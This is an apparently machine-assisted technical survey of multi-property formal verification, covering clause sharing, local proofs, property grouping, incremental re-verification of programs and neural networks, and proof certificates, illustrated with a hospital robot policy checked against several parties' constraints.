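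Clauses found while proving one constraint can help prove others. If a constraint *Q* and a set of clauses *G* form an inductive invariant, every reachable state satisfies *G*. Whether this holds depends only on the policy and the world model, so IC3 can start from *R* ∧ *G* to prove another party's constraint *R*. The maintenance department's constraint, that no robot is ever at full speed next to an exit, would follow from the clause above without any search.

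Even the privacy officer can use these clauses. The privacy check runs two copies of the hospital side by side, and *G* holds in both because each copy is always in a reachable state. The check also needs clauses that relate the two copies, which the other parties' proofs don't supply. *SecIC3* speeds up this part by using the symmetry between the copies. It made proofs up to 49.3 times faster on ten hardware designs.

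Goldberg and colleagues measured the effect of reusing clauses. On a design called 6s124, separate checks without reuse left 505 of 630 properties unsolved after ten hours. With reuse, the tool solved all 630 in 1.9 hours. On 6s407, reuse cut the number of unsolved properties from 270 to none and the time from ten hours to 35 minutes. The exception was 6s256, which has only five properties. The tool solved all five in 15 minutes without reuse, but with reuse it left one unsolved after 2.9 hours.

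Sharing clauses can slow verification because the solver has to process every clause it receives. *SISCO* (Das, Hazra and colleagues) shows this on a design with 150 properties. Without sharing, verification took 88 seconds. Sharing all clauses raised the number of clauses from about 23,000 to over a million and the time to 816 seconds. The paper's tool, which shares only clauses that contain many of the same variables as the current proof, took 83 seconds. On another design, checks without sharing left 158 of 163 properties undecided, while the existing sharing method and the selective one each left six.

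The same choice arises in software verification. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) checked firmware that isolates programs from one another. When ESBMC checked all properties in a single formula, it finished most tasks in seconds but stopped at the first violation. When it made a separate solver call for each property, it could report every violation but took minutes per task, and more than 5,000 seconds for one. A second tool, CBMC, also checks every property but keeps what its solver has learned, and it finished most tasks in seconds. Wu and colleagues attribute part of its speed advantage to better handling of text strings.

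### Proofs that assume everyone else's constraint

Goldberg and colleagues' tool reuses clauses, but when it checks one property, it also assumes that all the others hold, whether or not anyone has proved them. They call a proof that relies on these assumptions local, and an ordinary proof without them global.

To make the assumption precise, they change the system so that every run stops at the first state that violates any property. A local proof then shows that no run stops because it violates the property being checked. If any property fails in the original system, some run has a first bad state. All the properties held before that state, so any property it violates fails its local check. Therefore, if every local check succeeds, all the properties hold globally. Unlike ordinary assume-guarantee reasoning, the method never has to prove its assumptions separately. But it relies on every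 violation having a first bad state, so it doesn't apply directly to the patients' constraint, which is about a probability.

When some local checks fail, the failed properties form the debugging set. Every run that violates the conjunction violates a member of this set first, so these are the properties whose violations should be repaired first. Suppose the hospital's policy sometimes lets a robot reach a square next to an exit at full speed, and the robot blocks the exit a step later. The policy violates both the maintenance department's constraint and the fire officer's, but only the first is in the debugging set. The fire officer's constraint holds locally because a robot blocks an exit only after the maintenance constraint has failed.

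Local checking saves the verifier from searching for long counterexamples. In an artificial example, a counter should reset at a limit, but because of a design error it resets only when a certain signal is on. One property is that the signal is always on, and another is that the counter never passes the limit. The first fails immediately. Refuting the second globally requires a run that counts up to the limit. For an 18-bit counter, the standard tool ABC took 1,278 seconds to settle both properties, and for a 20-bit counter it didn't finish within an hour. The local checks took 0.02 seconds for either size.

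Local checking was also much faster on real designs with faults. On 6s207, joint checking found 10 of 33 properties false in ten hours and settled none of the rest. Local checks took 22 seconds and showed that two properties fail and the other 31 hold locally. Separate checks with the same clause reuse but without the assumptions left 23 properties unsolved after seven hours, so the assumptions account for most of the gain.

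A local check shows only that a requirement does not fail before some other requirement does. The fire officer wants to know whether an exit is ever blocked, so passing this check alone is no reason to lift a veto. Every party's check must succeed before the local proofs together show that no requirement ever fails.

In tests on four designs with thousands of properties, Goldberg and colleagues checked the first 100, and in two cases also the first 200 and 500. Joint checking had ten hours in total, and each local proof had 18 minutes:

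| Design | Properties checked | Joint checking | Local proofs with clause reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6s400 | 100 | None solved in 10 h | 3 unsolved, 3,167 s |
| 6s355 | 100 | None solved in 10 h | 2 unsolved, 2,175 s |
| 6s289 | 100 | 2,817 s | 1,974 s |
| 6s289 | 200 | 1,095 s | 2 unsolved, 1.1 h |
| 6s289 | 500 | 100 unsolved, 10 h | 3 unsolved, 2.1 h |
| 6s403 | 100 | 919 s | 1,126 s |
| 6s403 | 200 | 828 s | 1 unsolved, 2,329 s |
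| 6s403 | 500 | 717 s | 1 unsolved, 3,265 s |

On 6s403, joint checking became faster as the number of properties rose from 100 to 500, presumably because the added properties supplied conditions that the checker would otherwise have had to find. On 6s289, it also became faster between 100 and 200 properties, but it stalled at 500. Goldberg and colleagues give two reasons why joint checking can stall. A few very hard properties can hold up all the others, and properties that each depend on a small part of the design can together depend on most of it.

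On eight other designs, where all properties were true, joint checking was faster on four and local proofs were faster on the other four. Joint checking solved every property, while local proofs left three unsolved. Local proofs solved those three as well when the properties were checked in a different order.

Local proofs also suit parallel computing. Goldberg and colleagues randomly picked nine of the 10,789 properties of 6s289. Global proofs took 9.9 to 370 seconds each, while no local proof took more than 7.7 seconds, even without shared clauses. The local proofs averaged 3.4 seconds. At that rate, proving all 10,789 properties locally would take about ten hours on one processor, or a few seconds with one processor per property. Each extra property gives the other proofs another assumption to use, so adding properties can make each proof easier.

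The assumptions can also slow IC3 down. Normally it widens a dangerous state into a large set of similar states and excludes the whole set at once. If every state in the set must satisfy all the assumed properties, the set can become very small. Under this rule, the tool left 618 of the 630 properties of 6s124 unsolved after ten hours. Goldberg and colleagues therefore let the tool ignore the assumptions during this step and have it repeat the check under the rule if a false counterexample appears.

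### Grouping similar properties

Grouped checking is a compromise between the two extremes. Dureja and colleagues group properties by their cones of influence, the parts of the design that can affect them. Each property gets a list of bits with one position for every register and input, set to 1 if that variable is in its cone. The affinity of two properties is

affinity(*p*₁, *p*₂) = 1 − (positions where the lists differ) / (length of the lists).

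When the hospital's robots followed a fixed timetable, each party's cone had 12 of the model's 40 variables, and any two cones shared six. Twelve variables were therefore in only one of the two cones, which gives an affinity of 1 − 12/40 = 0.7. Dureja and colleagues use a threshold of 0.9, which would put these parties in separate groups. Under the AI policy, all five cones may contain the same 36 variables. Every affinity would then be 1, and the method would put all the parties in one group, however different their constraints are.

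The grouping has three levels:

1. Merge properties whose cones are identical.
2. Merge properties that depend on the same large blocks of interconnected registers, if those blocks contain at least 90% of all the variables.
3. Merge groups whose lists are nearly the same. The tool cuts each list into 16-bit pieces, replaces every piece with a similar standard piece, and merges lists that have become identical.

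Level two guarantees an affinity of at least 0.9 within each group, and at these settings level three guarantees at least 0.675. No level compares every property with every other, so grouping time grows almost linearly with the number of properties. On a design with 30,628 properties (469 million pairs), grouping took 0.42 seconds, while a standard clustering method took 2.65 hours. The clustering method produced better groups, but they shortened the later verification by only about 14 minutes.

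Dureja and colleagues compared the three ways of checking on 48 competition designs with more than 100 properties each. Grouped checking was up to 400 times faster than checking properties one by one, with a median of 4.3, and up to 72 times faster than checking them all together, with a median of 3.5. On nine proprietary designs, it was 1.4 to 4.4 times faster than one-by-one checking. The largest reduction in time was on a design with 9,371 properties, from 52.7 hours to 11.9.

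They also list five designs on which checking all properties together was fastest. For one design, checking 1,506 properties took 18.6 hours one by one, 4.8 hours in groups and 1.5 hours together. Within each of the five designs, most properties had the same outcome, either true or false, so repeating the work for each group brought little benefit.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of similarity from that of group size. They divided the properties of 24 designs into the same number of groups in two ways, once by affinity and once by sorting them by cone size alone and splitting them into equal parts. The groups of similar properties were always faster to verify, by a median factor of 2.5. Checking the other groups was often slower than checking each property alone.

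### Starting jointly and splitting when progress stalls

A verifier can form the groups as it runs. In *On-the-Fly Decomposition of Specifications in Software Model Checking* (2016), Apel, Beyer and colleagues start with all properties together and split the set when it becomes too hard to check. They tested this on Linux kernel modules, mostly drivers, with 14 rules for correct kernel use. One rule forbids a process from acquiring the same lock twice, and another requires a driver to release every USB device it has reserved.

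An example with five rules and one driver shows how hard it is to predict which rules can be checked together quickly. Checking the five separately took 174 seconds in total, while a joint check hadn't finished after an hour and a half. Three of the rules took 3,200 seconds as a group, about 20 times as long as separately, although no pair among the five took even twice as long as its two rules did separately. Testing the parties' constraints in pairs could therefore miss a slow combination of three.

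Joint checking was faster than separate checking on 80% of the 250 modules, and the average speedup was a factor of 5.2. But joint checking took 97 hours in total, compared with 53 for separate checking, and 5.6% of the results were lost, meaning that separate checks produced an answer and the joint check did not. Fourteen modules reached the time limit of three and a half hours without any result, which accounts for about half of the 97 hours.

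The best splitting strategy avoided most of this. It gives the whole set 15 minutes and counts how often each rule forces the verifier to add detail to its simplified model. If a rule has done so at least ten times, and at least twice as often as any other, the verifier sets it aside. It then checks the rules that seem irrelevant to the module together, and the remaining ones individually. The strategy took 33 hours and lost 0.46% of the results.

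On all 4,336 modules, the strategy reduced the total time from 400 hours to 130 and lost 0.4% of the results. These figures include the time spent reading and preparing each program, which joint checking does only once. They probably overstate the gain for a hospital, since none of the 14 rules was relevant to 2,347 of the modules. Each lost result would leave some party without a verdict, so the verifier would have to rerun those checks with more time.

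### Groups chosen by a neural network

*MPBMC* (Guha Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) groups properties by what the relevant circuitry computes rather than by which parts it contains. A graph neural network takes the gates and connections in each property's cone and produces a list of numbers, and the tool clusters properties with similar lists. A property can belong to several clusters. The tool first tries clusters on 20 known designs and records which cluster helps each property most. For a new design, it finds the most similar known design and copies its grouping.

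The study uses bounded model checking, which looks for violations within one step, then two, and so on until time runs out. The competition records list all ten test designs as undecided, so the study measures how much deeper the search went when properties were checked in a group than when a property was checked alone. A deeper search makes a hidden violation less likely but doesn't prove that there is none.

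The average gain in depth ranged from 14% on one design to 430% on another. These averages appear to leave out the properties that didn't gain, because the smallest gain listed for every design is positive. Among the properties that the study counts as influenced by their cluster, all gained depth on two designs, but only 36% did on another.

Guha Roy and colleagues also tested the cone-based groups of Dureja and colleagues. On one design, these groups reduced the search depth by 44% on average and by 88% for the worst-affected property. On another, they increased it by 1,111% on average, compared with 238% for the neural network's groups. Of the ten designs, the neural network's groups had the higher average gain on five and the cone-based groups on four. The cone-based method formed no groups on the tenth. The hospital would have trouble using the neural network's method, because it has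 no library of similar hospitals that someone has already verified.

### Similarity, difficulty and number

The number of properties is a poor predictor of which method will be fastest. Checking 500 properties jointly took 12 minutes on 6s403, but checking five rules jointly on one Linux driver didn't finish in an hour and a half. The fastest method depends more on whether the proofs need similar facts and whether a few properties are much harder than the rest.

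Kumar (2026), in *Dynamic Property Ordering for Efficient Multi-Property Bounded Model Checking*, shows the effect of uneven difficulty on 40 hardware designs, with an hour for each. Two schedules divided the hour among individual properties, favouring those that seemed to be making progress. Each schedule solved more properties than joint checking on 14 designs and the same number on the other 26. On one design, joint checking solved none, the two schedules solved 9 and 120, and giving every property an equal share of the hour solved 140.

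The verification method can even reverse a result. When Goldberg and colleagues checked the 897 properties of the design 6s380 jointly with IC3, about 500 were still undecided after ten hours. Dureja and colleagues first simplified the design, which left 149 properties, and then ran several methods side by side. Checking those 149 together took 13 seconds, because bounded model checking quickly refuted 145 of them.

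For twenty parties with "always" constraints and a model with too many states to list, a reasonable plan is to check all the constraints jointly for a short time and then switch to local proofs that share clauses. If the model has only 10,000 states, the choice of method hardly matters, since one pass through the states can check all these constraints.

The hardware studies are not fully independent, because most of their designs come from the 2012 and 2013 rounds of the same competition and several appear in more than one study. Their properties are all of the "always" type or similar, so the results don't cover the patients' requirement about a probability or the privacy officer's requirement comparing runs.

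Engineers wrote the circuit properties and the Linux rules to describe the correct behaviour of a single product, which may explain why so many proofs could share facts. Rival parties might still benefit from sharing, because clauses describe the policy rather than the parties' interests. Local proofs would suit rival parties less well, because each party's proof would depend on constraints that the others can withdraw.

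## Experiments on re-verification after one constraint changes

After the first round of verification, parties revise their constraints and engineers revise the policy. The verifier can start again each time or build on its earlier results. How much it can reuse depends on what changed:

| Change | What survives | What needs work |
|---|---|---|
| A party loosens its constraint | The old proof | Nothing, if the old constraint was proved. Old counterexamples need replaying, since they may now be acceptable |
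| A party tightens its constraint | Old counterexamples, and the old invariant as a true statement about the system | A check of whether the invariant implies the new constraint, and a further search if it doesn't |
| A party adds new vocabulary | The other parties' results, if the old model was faithful | Possibly a more detailed model, then that party's check |
| A party withdraws | Every proof that didn't assume its constraint | The proofs that did |
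| The policy changes | No result for certain | Every party's check, with old invariants and counterexamples as starting points |

If the insurer raises its limit from two squares per step to three, every run that met the old limit also meets the new one. If it lowers the limit to one, every run that broke the old limit also breaks the new one. Some revisions need no new computation, whether they tighten or loosen the constraint. To check the patients' ten-step deadline, the verifier computed *p*₁₀ in ten rounds, producing *p*₈ along the way. If it kept *p*₈, it can check an eight-step deadline by looking up that value. A twelve-step deadline needs no check, because *p*₁₂ can't be lower than *p*₁₀.

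Re-verification can take much more work when the changed constraint uses a term the model lacks. Suppose the insurer adds a lower limit for robots carrying glass, but the model doesn't record what robots carry. Engineers then have to add this detail to the model and show that it matches the real hospital. The other parties' proofs remain valid if the old model allowed everything the new one does, except proofs of constraints that require another run to exist.

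A change to the policy can be less serious than it appears in the table. If the new policy gives the same answer as the old one in every state the old one could reach, it visits the same states and all five results still hold. But to confirm this, the verifier must query the new policy in all 10,000 states, which takes far longer than most of the checks themselves if the policy is slow. Reusing old proofs would therefore save little in a hospital of this size. Reuse matters more when there are too many states to list.

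### Saved invariants

An inductive invariant proves an "always" constraint if it implies that constraint. When the constraint changes, the verifier only has to test this implication again, which it can do without exploring the system. If the test fails, the old invariant still reduces the number of states the search has to consider.

When the policy changes, some steps may no longer preserve the invariant. The verifier can test each clause of the old invariant against the new policy and drop those that some step now breaks. Other clauses may have depended on a dropped one, so the verifier repeats the test until every step preserves the remaining clauses. It then searches for any other clauses the proof needs.

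### Saved levels of detail in Linux drivers

Software verifiers can also save the level of detail that a proof needed, as a list of facts to track, such as whether a lock is free. Beyer, Löwe and colleagues (2013) call this list the precision in *Precision Reuse for Efficient Regression Verification*. After checking one version of a program by counterexample-guided refinement, their verifier saves the final list in a text file, noting which functions each fact applies to. For the next version, it starts from the saved list and adds facts only if new false alarms appear.

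The verifier still checks the whole new program, so an outdated or even wrong file can slow the check but can't make the result wrong.

Beyer and colleagues tested reuse on 1,119 revisions of 62 Linux drivers and six rules for correct kernel use, which gave 4,193 verification tasks. With one analysis method, reuse cut the total analysis time from 83,000 seconds to 23,000 and let the tool solve 30 more tasks. The average speedup was a factor of 4.3, excluding each driver's first version, which had nothing to reuse. The gain is smaller when the time to start the tool and read the program is included, with the total falling from 99,000 seconds to 38,000. With a second analysis method, the total including this time fell only from 28,000 seconds to 20,000.

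The tasks exclude versions known to break a rule, which leave the verifier less to reuse. In one driver with a locking bug, the verifier stopped at the bug each time and never derived all the facts needed for a full proof. The first version without the bug took 4.5 seconds to verify with reuse and 5.0 without. The next such version took about one second with reuse. A verifier would likewise have little to reuse when checking a repaired hospital policy whose earlier versions kept failing a party's check.

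Newer tools benefit less from reuse. Somorjai's *Regression Verification with Precision Reuse* reports that when the study was repeated, reuse still helped in most cases but no longer in all, because refinement now takes up a smaller share of the verification time. SoSy-Lab's *Publications about Regression Verification* lists the repeated study as a 2026 conference paper Somorjai wrote with Jakobs.

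### Small edits and large edits

It would be convenient if the work of re-verification were proportional to the size of the change. Beyer and colleagues' results for one USB driver and one rule show that it isn't:

| Lines changed since the previous version | Analysis without reuse | Analysis with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 593 | 6.0 s | 0.78 s |
| 707 | 15 s | 7.2 s |
| 478 | 14 s | 3.2 s |
| 2 | 15 s | 3.2 s |

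With reuse, the two-line edit took as long to check as the 478-line edit. Neither required new facts, but in both cases the verifier had to explore the whole program again at the saved level of detail. The 707-line edit took longer because it required a new fact. The time therefore depended much more on the size of the program and on whether the old facts were still sufficient than on the number of edited lines.

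Larger edits reduced the speedup somewhat. When Beyer and colleagues used only every fourth version, the average change grew from 688 lines to 1,579, and the average speedup fell from 4.3 times to 3.0 times.

Re-verification work should be more proportional to the size of an edit when the verifier saves results for separate parts of a program. *Efficient Summary Reuse for Software Regression Verification* describes a method that stores a summary of what each procedure and loop does. An edit to one procedure can leave the summaries of the others intact. Reusing the summaries saved 84% to 93% of the analysis time on 3,675 revisions of 488 Linux drivers.

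A neural network doesn't have such parts. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) that program edits are often local, whereas most network updates change weights in one or many layers. The software results are therefore a poor guide to re-verifying the hospital's policy after engineers retrain it.

### Saved search trees for neural networks

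Most complete verifiers for neural networks use branch and bound. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the network ever commands a speed above the limit when the floor sensor reads "wet":

1. The verifier computes a rough upper bound on the speed over all inputs with a wet floor. If the bound is within the limit, the constraint holds.
2. If the bound is too high, the verifier looks for a real violation. If it finds none, it picks a ReLU neuron and considers separately the inputs that switch it on and those that switch it off. The bounds are usually tighter in each case.
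3. It continues splitting until it has proved every case or found a violation.

The splits form a tree, and its leaves, the final cases, together cover all the inputs. Ugare and colleagues reuse this tree after engineers modify the network. The verifier computes new bounds for the leaves instead of starting from the top, and it splits a leaf further only if the new bound is inconclusive. It also removes splits that helped little the first time. In their small worked example, checking the modified network from scratch takes nine bound computations. Starting from the old leaves takes five, and removing an unhelpful split reduces this to three.

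The experiments used networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits to make the networks run faster. The mean speedup from the method was 2.4x for networks that classify images and 3.8x for small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds. Easy checks became slightly slower because the method has to store the tree.

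The gain from reuse depends on how much the network changes. For a smaller digit network, the speedup was 4.4 after rounding to 16 bits but only 2.0 after the coarser rounding to 8 bits. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, reuse was faster than starting from scratch on all five networks. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five, and on one of them it took about 75% longer. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than what rounding or fine-tuning usually causes, so reuse might still help with a lightly adjusted policy, but probably not with one retrained from the beginning.

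For one class of weight changes, they prove how large a change the old tree can tolerate. This maximum is proportional to the margin by which the property held. The old tree therefore tolerates a larger update if the policy stays far below the insurer's speed limit than if the policy only just complies.

The same idea works when the network stays fixed and the query changes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the leaves from one query and starts the next query from them. This is safe whether a party tightens or loosens its constraint, because the verifier computes new bounds for each leaf.

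### Learned conflicts

A verifier can also keep some of its conclusions. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of neuron settings under which no violation can occur. For example, if no violation can occur with neuron 12 on and neuron 40 off, later searches can skip every case that contains that combination.

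This is safe only under a condition. A query consists of a set of inputs *X* and a set of undesired outputs *Y*, and it asks whether the network turns any input in *X* into an output in *Y*. A second query refines the first if both concern the same network and

*X*₂ ⊆ *X*₁ and *Y*₂ ⊆ *Y*₁.

Conflicts from the first query then hold for the second. For example, if the verifier has shown that no input violates the first query with neuron 12 on and neuron 40 off, no input can violate the second query with those settings either, because it would also violate the first.

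Elsaleh and colleagues call the refined query stricter because fewer inputs and outputs count as a violation, but for the party this means a *looser* constraint. If the insurer already had a proof for the tighter limit, it would need no new check, so the old conflicts help only when the earlier check failed or ran out of time. This could happen in a negotiation where the insurer asks for a limit of two squares per step, the policy fails, and the insurer settles for three. If the insurer tightens its limit instead, reusing the old conflicts is unsafe, because neuron settings that never produce a speed above three may well produce one above two.

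Under this definition, each party's own query also refines a joint query that asks whether the network violates *any* party's constraint, because the joint query covers all the parties' inputs and undesired outputs. If the joint check ran out of time, the separate checks could reuse the conflicts it had found, though Elsaleh and colleagues don't test this.

Their experiments cover three tasks. In the first, the verifier searched for the largest change to an image of a digit that does not alter its classification, trying larger and smaller changes in turn. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 315.6 seconds to 233.5, a speedup of 1.35 times. In the second, the verifier split difficult queries about a spacecraft docking controller into smaller input regions and reused the conflicts from the larger regions. The average time fell from 84.1 seconds to 43.9, a speedup of 1.92 times.

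The third task was to find a small set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts the verifier could reuse, and for those images the average set shrank from 848.5 pixels to 844.2.

### Shared regions inside a network

Constraints on the same network can also share part of a proof. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that different sets of inputs often become similar as they pass through the layers. The verifier first finds a region of values at an early layer and proves that everything in it leads to the correct output. For each later set of inputs, it computes the possible values only up to that layer. If those values lie inside the proved region, it can stop.

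Let *r* be the number of constraints and *t*ₜ the time needed to prepare the region. For each constraint, let *t*꜀ be the time to compare it with the region, *t*ᵣ the time to verify the remaining layers, and *ρ* the share of constraints that match. Reuse saves time when

*r* · (*ρ* · *t*ᵣ − *t*꜀) > *t*ₜ.

With few constraints, preparing the region may take longer than it saves.

Fischer and colleagues checked many constraints for each image. To prove that altering any two-by-two-pixel patch doesn't change a digit's classification, the verifier has to check 729 positions. The researchers used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons and nine layers of 500. Verification was 1.2 to 2 times as fast for patches and 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast for slightly rotated images. On the smaller digit network, 94% of the patch positions matched the region, but on small colour photographs only about a third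 did.

Saving more regions didn't always help. With four saved regions instead of one, slightly more patches matched, but the average time rose to 3.49 seconds per image, compared with 2.14 seconds without any reuse.

All these constraints required the same output and differed only in their inputs, whereas the hospital's parties care about different outputs. A region that is safe under the insurer's speed limit may not be safe under the fire officer's requirement, so the verifier would have to prove it again for each party from that layer on.

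### The size of the networks

These speedups are small compared with the differences between verifiers, so switching tools could save more time than reusing proofs. In one test from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one tool took 5.66 seconds and another took 117.

Neither option makes it practical to verify the largest AI models. The digit network that Elsaleh and colleagues used in 2026 has two layers of 256 neurons, or about 269,000 weights. Even with reuse, the verifier found the largest safe change for only 185 of 1,000 images before time ran out. A language model with 100 billion weights is about 370,000 times larger. If such a model steers the robots, the hospital has to rely on listing states, simulation, or a filter that blocks forbidden actions.

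### Shared lemmas and record keeping

Reusing clauses across the parties' proofs saves work at first but can make later changes more disruptive. Suppose the verifier has derived a clause stating that there is never more than one robot in the lift lobby, and twenty parties' proofs use it. Engineers then change one number in the policy, and two robots sometimes wait there together. All twenty proofs now rely on a false clause, even though none of the parties mentioned the lobby and all their constraints may still hold. A single new clause might repair all the proofs, or each might need its own search. Elsaleh and colleagues note that in related problems, such as updating computations on a changing graph, extensive recomputation can be unavoidable in the worst case.

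To know which proofs are affected, the verifier has to record what each one depends on. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which verifies successive versions of compiled programs, reuses an earlier result only if the formula, the checker, the specification and the solver's settings all match. It recomputes what a changed program must satisfy before looking for a match, and it never treats an unresolved check as a proof. Its timings include the time spent making these comparisons, authenticating stored evidence, updating dependencies and writing to disk. Timings that leave out this work overstate the savings.

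Saved precisions can take up little storage space. Those for all 4,193 of Beyer and colleagues' tasks took up about 250 kilobytes with the first analysis method. Saved facts can still slow the verifier when they no longer suit the program. In one driver, three loops used the same counter variable, and the verifier applied facts needed for one loop to all three. Checks that finished both with and without reuse took about 50% longer with it, although reuse also raised the number of solved versions from 12 to 18.

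None of these timings includes human labour, which matters more when people write the proofs by hand, as they did for the seL4 kernel.

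## Certificates for each party and results from different verifiers

Saved proofs help the parties as well as the verifier. Twenty parties are unlikely to all trust the same verifier, but they don't have to if each proof comes with a certificate they can check themselves.

### Who finds the proof and who checks it

This division of labour comes from operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for the core of an operating system to run untrusted programs safely and at full speed. The system publishes its safety rules, and the program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys them. The system checks the proof once, before it runs the program. For small programs that filter network traffic, the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

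This method is called proof-carrying code. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* why the recipient doesn't need to trust the program's author. Both use the program and the safety rules to compute the statement that needs proving, so the author can't substitute an easier one. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. The author does all the difficult work, and can use slow tools or do parts of the proof by hand.

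In the hospital, the policy's developer would search for one proof per constraint. Each party would derive the formal question from its own constraint and the shared world model, then run the checker. For each new party, the developer would run one more search and the new party would run one check.

### A certificate for the fire officer

The certificate for an "always" constraint can be an inductive invariant *I*. For the fire officer, *I* is "no exit is blocked, and no robot is at full speed on a square next to one". The checker tests three conditions:

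1. *I* holds at the start. The robots begin parked at their charging stations, away from the exits.
2. Every step preserves *I*. Whatever the surroundings do, the policy's action in a state that satisfies *I* leads to another state that satisfies *I*. For example, a robot two squares from an exit always brakes before it reaches the next square.
3. *I* implies the constraint. Here "no exit is blocked" is simply the first half of *I*.

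"No exit is blocked" isn't inductive on its own, so it would fail the second condition even if the policy never blocks an exit. A failed check therefore shows only that the certificate is inadequate.

Hardware verifiers use certificates of the same form. In *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022), a certificate contains an inductive invariant. A checker verifies it with three queries to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of yes-or-no variables can be satisfied. The verification algorithm IC3 already produces such an invariant when it proves a property. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) reports that a separate checker could confirm all of its IC3 proofs with acceptable additional time and memory.

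Certificates are harder to produce when a tool simplifies the system first, because the invariant then describes the simplified version. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) shows how to translate the certificate back for one kind of simplification. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* describes producing certificates for ABC's dprove as difficult and perhaps infeasible with current methods. Parties that insist on certificates may therefore have fewer verifiers to choose from.

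With only 10,000 reachable states, the certificate could be a list of them. The checker confirms that the starting state is on the list and that no step leads off it. Those two tests don't involve any party's constraint, so the fire officer, the staff and the insurer can share them, and then each can scan the list for violations of its own constraint. But checking this list takes about as long as a new search, because the checker needs the policy's action in every state and has to follow every transition.

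### Certificates for other kinds of results

When a SAT solver reports that a formula has no solution, its certificate can be a resolution proof. Suppose the formula asks for a fast robot on a wet floor, given a policy that slows down on wet floors:

1. The floor is dry, or the robot is slow.
2. The floor is wet.
3. The robot is not slow.

Statements 1 and 2 together imply "the robot is slow", which contradicts statement 3. A real proof may have millions of such steps, and the checker confirms each one. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) describes how solvers came to produce proofs that are easier to check. In the LRAT format, each new statement comes with the numbers of the earlier statements that justify it, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. With the solver CaDiCaL, checking such a proof now takes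 less time than solving the formula. Solvers have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and bugs are easy to miss.

For a bound on a probability, the certificate is a list of numbers. Suppose a party requires that a robot carrying medicine ever get stuck with a probability of at most 0.01. The certificate gives a number *x*(*s*) for every state, which is 1 if the robot is stuck there. For every other state, the checker tests whether

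*x*(*s*) ≥ Σ P(*s*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′).

If the inequality holds in every state, *x*(*s*) is at least the true probability of getting stuck from *s*, and the party only has to look up the value of *x* at the starting state. In a decision process, where some choices are still open, the inequality must hold for every choice for the bound to cover the worst case.

For a lower bound on a probability, such as that of eventually delivering the medicine, the inequality is reversed, but satisfying it is not enough. If a robot waits in a corridor forever, setting *x* = 1 there satisfies the reversed inequality, 1 ≤ 1, although the medicine never arrives. The certificate therefore also gives a distance to the goal for every state with a positive *x*, and the checker confirms that at least one possible next state is closer, which is not true for the waiting robot.

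Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, added fixed point certificates to a standard verifier and proved their checker correct. Two methods together certified 396 of 447 benchmark results. Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as verification without one when using exact arithmetic, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long with approximate arithmetic. The checker finished within a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually within 30 seconds for up to a million. Above ten million states, the verifier usually reached its 15-minute limit before producing a certificate.

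Ordinary floating-point arithmetic produced many invalid certificates, because rounding can push a number slightly past the value the inequality allows. Always rounding in the safe direction helped. Chatterjee and colleagues also found bugs in their own software through the checks.

A certificate is less useful for the patients' constraint. Computing *p*₁₀ takes only ten passes over the states, and checking a certificate takes at least one, so the patients might as well repeat the calculation.

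Parties can share a certificate if the policy has not yet been chosen. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) defines a single certificate for a conjunction of probability constraints. If the policy is fixed, one certificate per party is enough.

For a neural network, the certificate is the tree of cases from branch and bound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker that goes through the tree from the top. It confirms that the two branches at each split cover both settings of a neuron, on and off, and that no violation is possible at any leaf. Suppose that in one leaf, speed = 4 − *h*, where the neuron's output *h* is at least 1.5, and a violation means a speed of at least 3. Speed and *h* must add up to 4, but in a violation they would add up to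 at least 4.5. In a larger network, the leaf contains a weight for each equation, and the checker adds up the weighted equations to get a similar contradiction.

The number of splits in these trees can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and storing a complete proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). But a single input is enough to document a violation. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) relates this difference to the problem's NP-completeness, which guarantees short evidence for violations but not for their absence.

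A party with little computing power might be unable to check a very large proof. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) offers an alternative for resolution proofs, in which the party questions two provers. The main obstacle to using such protocols in practice has been the extra computing time the provers need.

### What a party still has to trust

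A valid certificate doesn't help if it proves the wrong statement. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* says that users of proof-carrying code have to trust two things: the formal definition of safety and the checker. The paper's checker is small enough for someone to examine in machine language. For the hospital's parties, the definition of safety includes both the world model and the translation of each party's constraint into a formula.

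The checker replaces the verifier as the program that must not have bugs. *Neural Network Verification Is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that neural network verifiers are usually too complex to verify, but the *Imandra* checker comes with a machine-checked proof of its central step. *TorchLean* (2026) has proved some basic methods for bounding a network's outputs correct in the proof assistant Lean, but its branch-and-bound search is still in progress. Chatterjee and colleagues verified their checker, but not the software that builds the decision process from a model description or reads the files.

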